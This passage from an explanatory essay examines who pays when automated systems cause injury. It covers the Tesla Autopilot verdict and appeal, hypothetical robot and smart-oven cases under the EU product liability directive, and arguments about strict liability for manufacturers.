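In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It also argued that Florida allows punitive damages only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and that a state appeal court had rejected them in a very similar Autopilot case. As a fallback, it asked the judge to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. The cap would reduce the punitive award if the court tripled only Tesla's share of the compensation, giving about $128 million, but not if it tripled the full $129 million, giving $387 million.

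Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The verdict stands for now, but the appeals court could order a new trial or throw out most of the damages.

### Whether the system advised, assisted or drove

The likely result would change with the role of the software in McGee's car. If a navigation app had merely told him to continue straight ahead, he would have controlled every movement, and a jury would probably have given him all or nearly all of the fault. If he had been using an approved Level 3 system on a suitable road, looking down wouldn't have been careless in itself, and the maker would have had most of the fault. A driverless taxi would have had no driver to share the fault. Autopilot was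 between these cases because it did enough of the driving for McGee to relax but left him legally responsible for all of it.

The pedal complicates this, because pressing it gave McGee control of the speed while Autopilot may still have been steering. The same issue arises in a later Texas crash, in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Her family sued both Tesla and the driver, who said Autopilot was on (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That finding weakens any claim that the software was driving. It doesn't necessarily rule out a claim about the design, because McGee also overrode his car's speed control and Tesla still bore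 a third of the fault.

How much the maker owes can depend as much on the country as on the facts. Under the EU directive, a third party's conduct doesn't reduce the maker's liability. If a European court found that a defect in the car had helped to cause the same crash, the maker could owe the bystanders all of their compensation instead of 33 percent, and would then have to recover McGee's share from him where national law allowed it. The maker would face no punitive damages under the directive. If McGee himself had been hurt, the court could have reduced or rejected his claim because of his own fault.

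### The robot and the oven under the new rules

If an EU household buys the robot in 2027, the scalded visitor can claim the whole sum from either the robot's maker or the model's developer. The maker is liable for a defective model from another company as well as for its own parts. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or from the maker's instructions, for example because the maker had asked for a model that needed no force sensor. The two companies can argue over their shares without making the visitor wait. But if the developer was a small business and the maker agreed by contract not to pursue it, the maker bears the cost.

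Proving the defect may still be hard. The robot stopped as its designers intended, so this isn't an obvious malfunction. The visitor would ask for the logs and argue that people can expect a kitchen robot to handle hot water safely. If the maker has the logs and withholds them, the court presumes a defect. If the maker never kept any, there may be nothing to disclose, and the visitor would have to rely on the rule for cases where proof is excessively difficult. Makers therefore have less incentive to keep logs than they would under a direct duty to do so.

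The visitor is less likely to sue the installer or the supervisor. An installer counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control before supplying it. Otherwise the visitor would have to show that the installer was negligent. A claim against the owner would also require negligence, but the owner's carelessness doesn't reduce the visitor's claim against the maker. Employers usually pay for their employees' negligence, so a claim over the supervisor's approval would fall mainly on the supervisor's employer.

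For the oven, liability depends largely on whether the manufacturer authorised the outside software. If the manufacturer built in another company's recipe service or consented to the connection, it is liable for defects in the service. If the owner connected an app that the manufacturer never authorised, the app's developer is liable for defects in the app, and the manufacturer is liable only for defects in the oven itself. Those could include a missing cut-out, because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products. The owner could also claim the price of a burnt-out oven from the developer of an unauthorised app, but not if the manufacturer had approved the connection.

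The cloth in the oven is a harder case because an ordinary oven would also set fire to it, so the fire alone doesn't prove a defect. But this oven has a camera, and an advertisement promising that it checks what is inside would raise the level of safety that buyers can expect. A court might reduce the owner's compensation because the owner left the cloth there. If the oven was defective and the fire spread to a neighbour's flat, the neighbour could still recover in full from the maker.

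### Should makers pay regardless of fault?

The case for strict liability is that the maker chooses the design, holds the data and can spread the cost over every buyer, while a bystander can do none of these. Strict liability also compensates victims in the part of Matthias's responsibility gap where tracing can't identify anyone at fault, because it doesn't require proof of fault.

The most common objection to strict liability is its cost, and the objection is stronger when the risk is poorly known. If 100,000 robots cause five serious scalds a year at €200,000 each (illustrative figures), strict liability costs €10 per robot per year, which few buyers would notice. If scalds were a hundred times as common, it would cost €1,000, and buyers would be right to take the high price as a warning. But there is almost no public injury data for household robots, so an insurer has to guess, and may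 charge a new company far more than its robots' injury record later justifies. Businesses also worry about the EU's presumptions. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that executives and lawyers at a Brussels meeting in March 2026 warned that differences between national laws would increase the risk of litigation.

The objection about careless users is central to the Tesla appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other industry groups, argues that manufacturers don't have to make foolproof products or insure against every reckless customer. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. A user's carelessness is a good reason to reduce that user's own compensation but a poor reason to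 reduce a bystander's, especially when the manufacturer has logged the carelessness 23 times.

The Chamber's argument about innovation deserves more weight. The Chamber says that Tesla faced liability for omitting further safety features because it had offered one, and that companies may respond by offering none. Suppose a driver-assistance system prevents 80 of every 100 injury crashes. A maker that had to pay for the remaining 20 would pay more than a rival whose cars have no assistance, since drivers' insurers would cover all 100 of the rival's crashes. The maker could charge more for the car because drivers' premiums should fall, but insurers might take years to recognise the benefit. Holding makers liable only for defects reduces the problem, because they then pay only for crashes that a reasonably safe design would have avoided. Some extra features also create new dangers. The Chamber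 notes that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for objects that aren't there and be hit from behind.

Unpredictable punitive damages deter companies more than predictable compensation does, and they made up over four fifths of the Benavides award. Settlements also keep the law unpredictable. In June 2026, Tesla settled a case over a pedestrian's death in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*), and by September it had settled another over an Autopilot death (Carscoops, 2026, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*). Neither settlement produced a ruling that other makers could follow.

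Strict liability is therefore easiest to defend when a machine acts without anyone's approval and injures a bystander, as a driverless taxi might, and hardest when software only advises an adult who has the time and information to check, as with an oven that suggests a temperature. The robot is closer to the taxi, because the visitor approved nothing and the supervisor could see very little. Even so, strict liability helps the visitor only if the liable company can pay. If the robot's maker has gone bankrupt, the directive allows countries to compensate victims through a national scheme but doesn't require them to.
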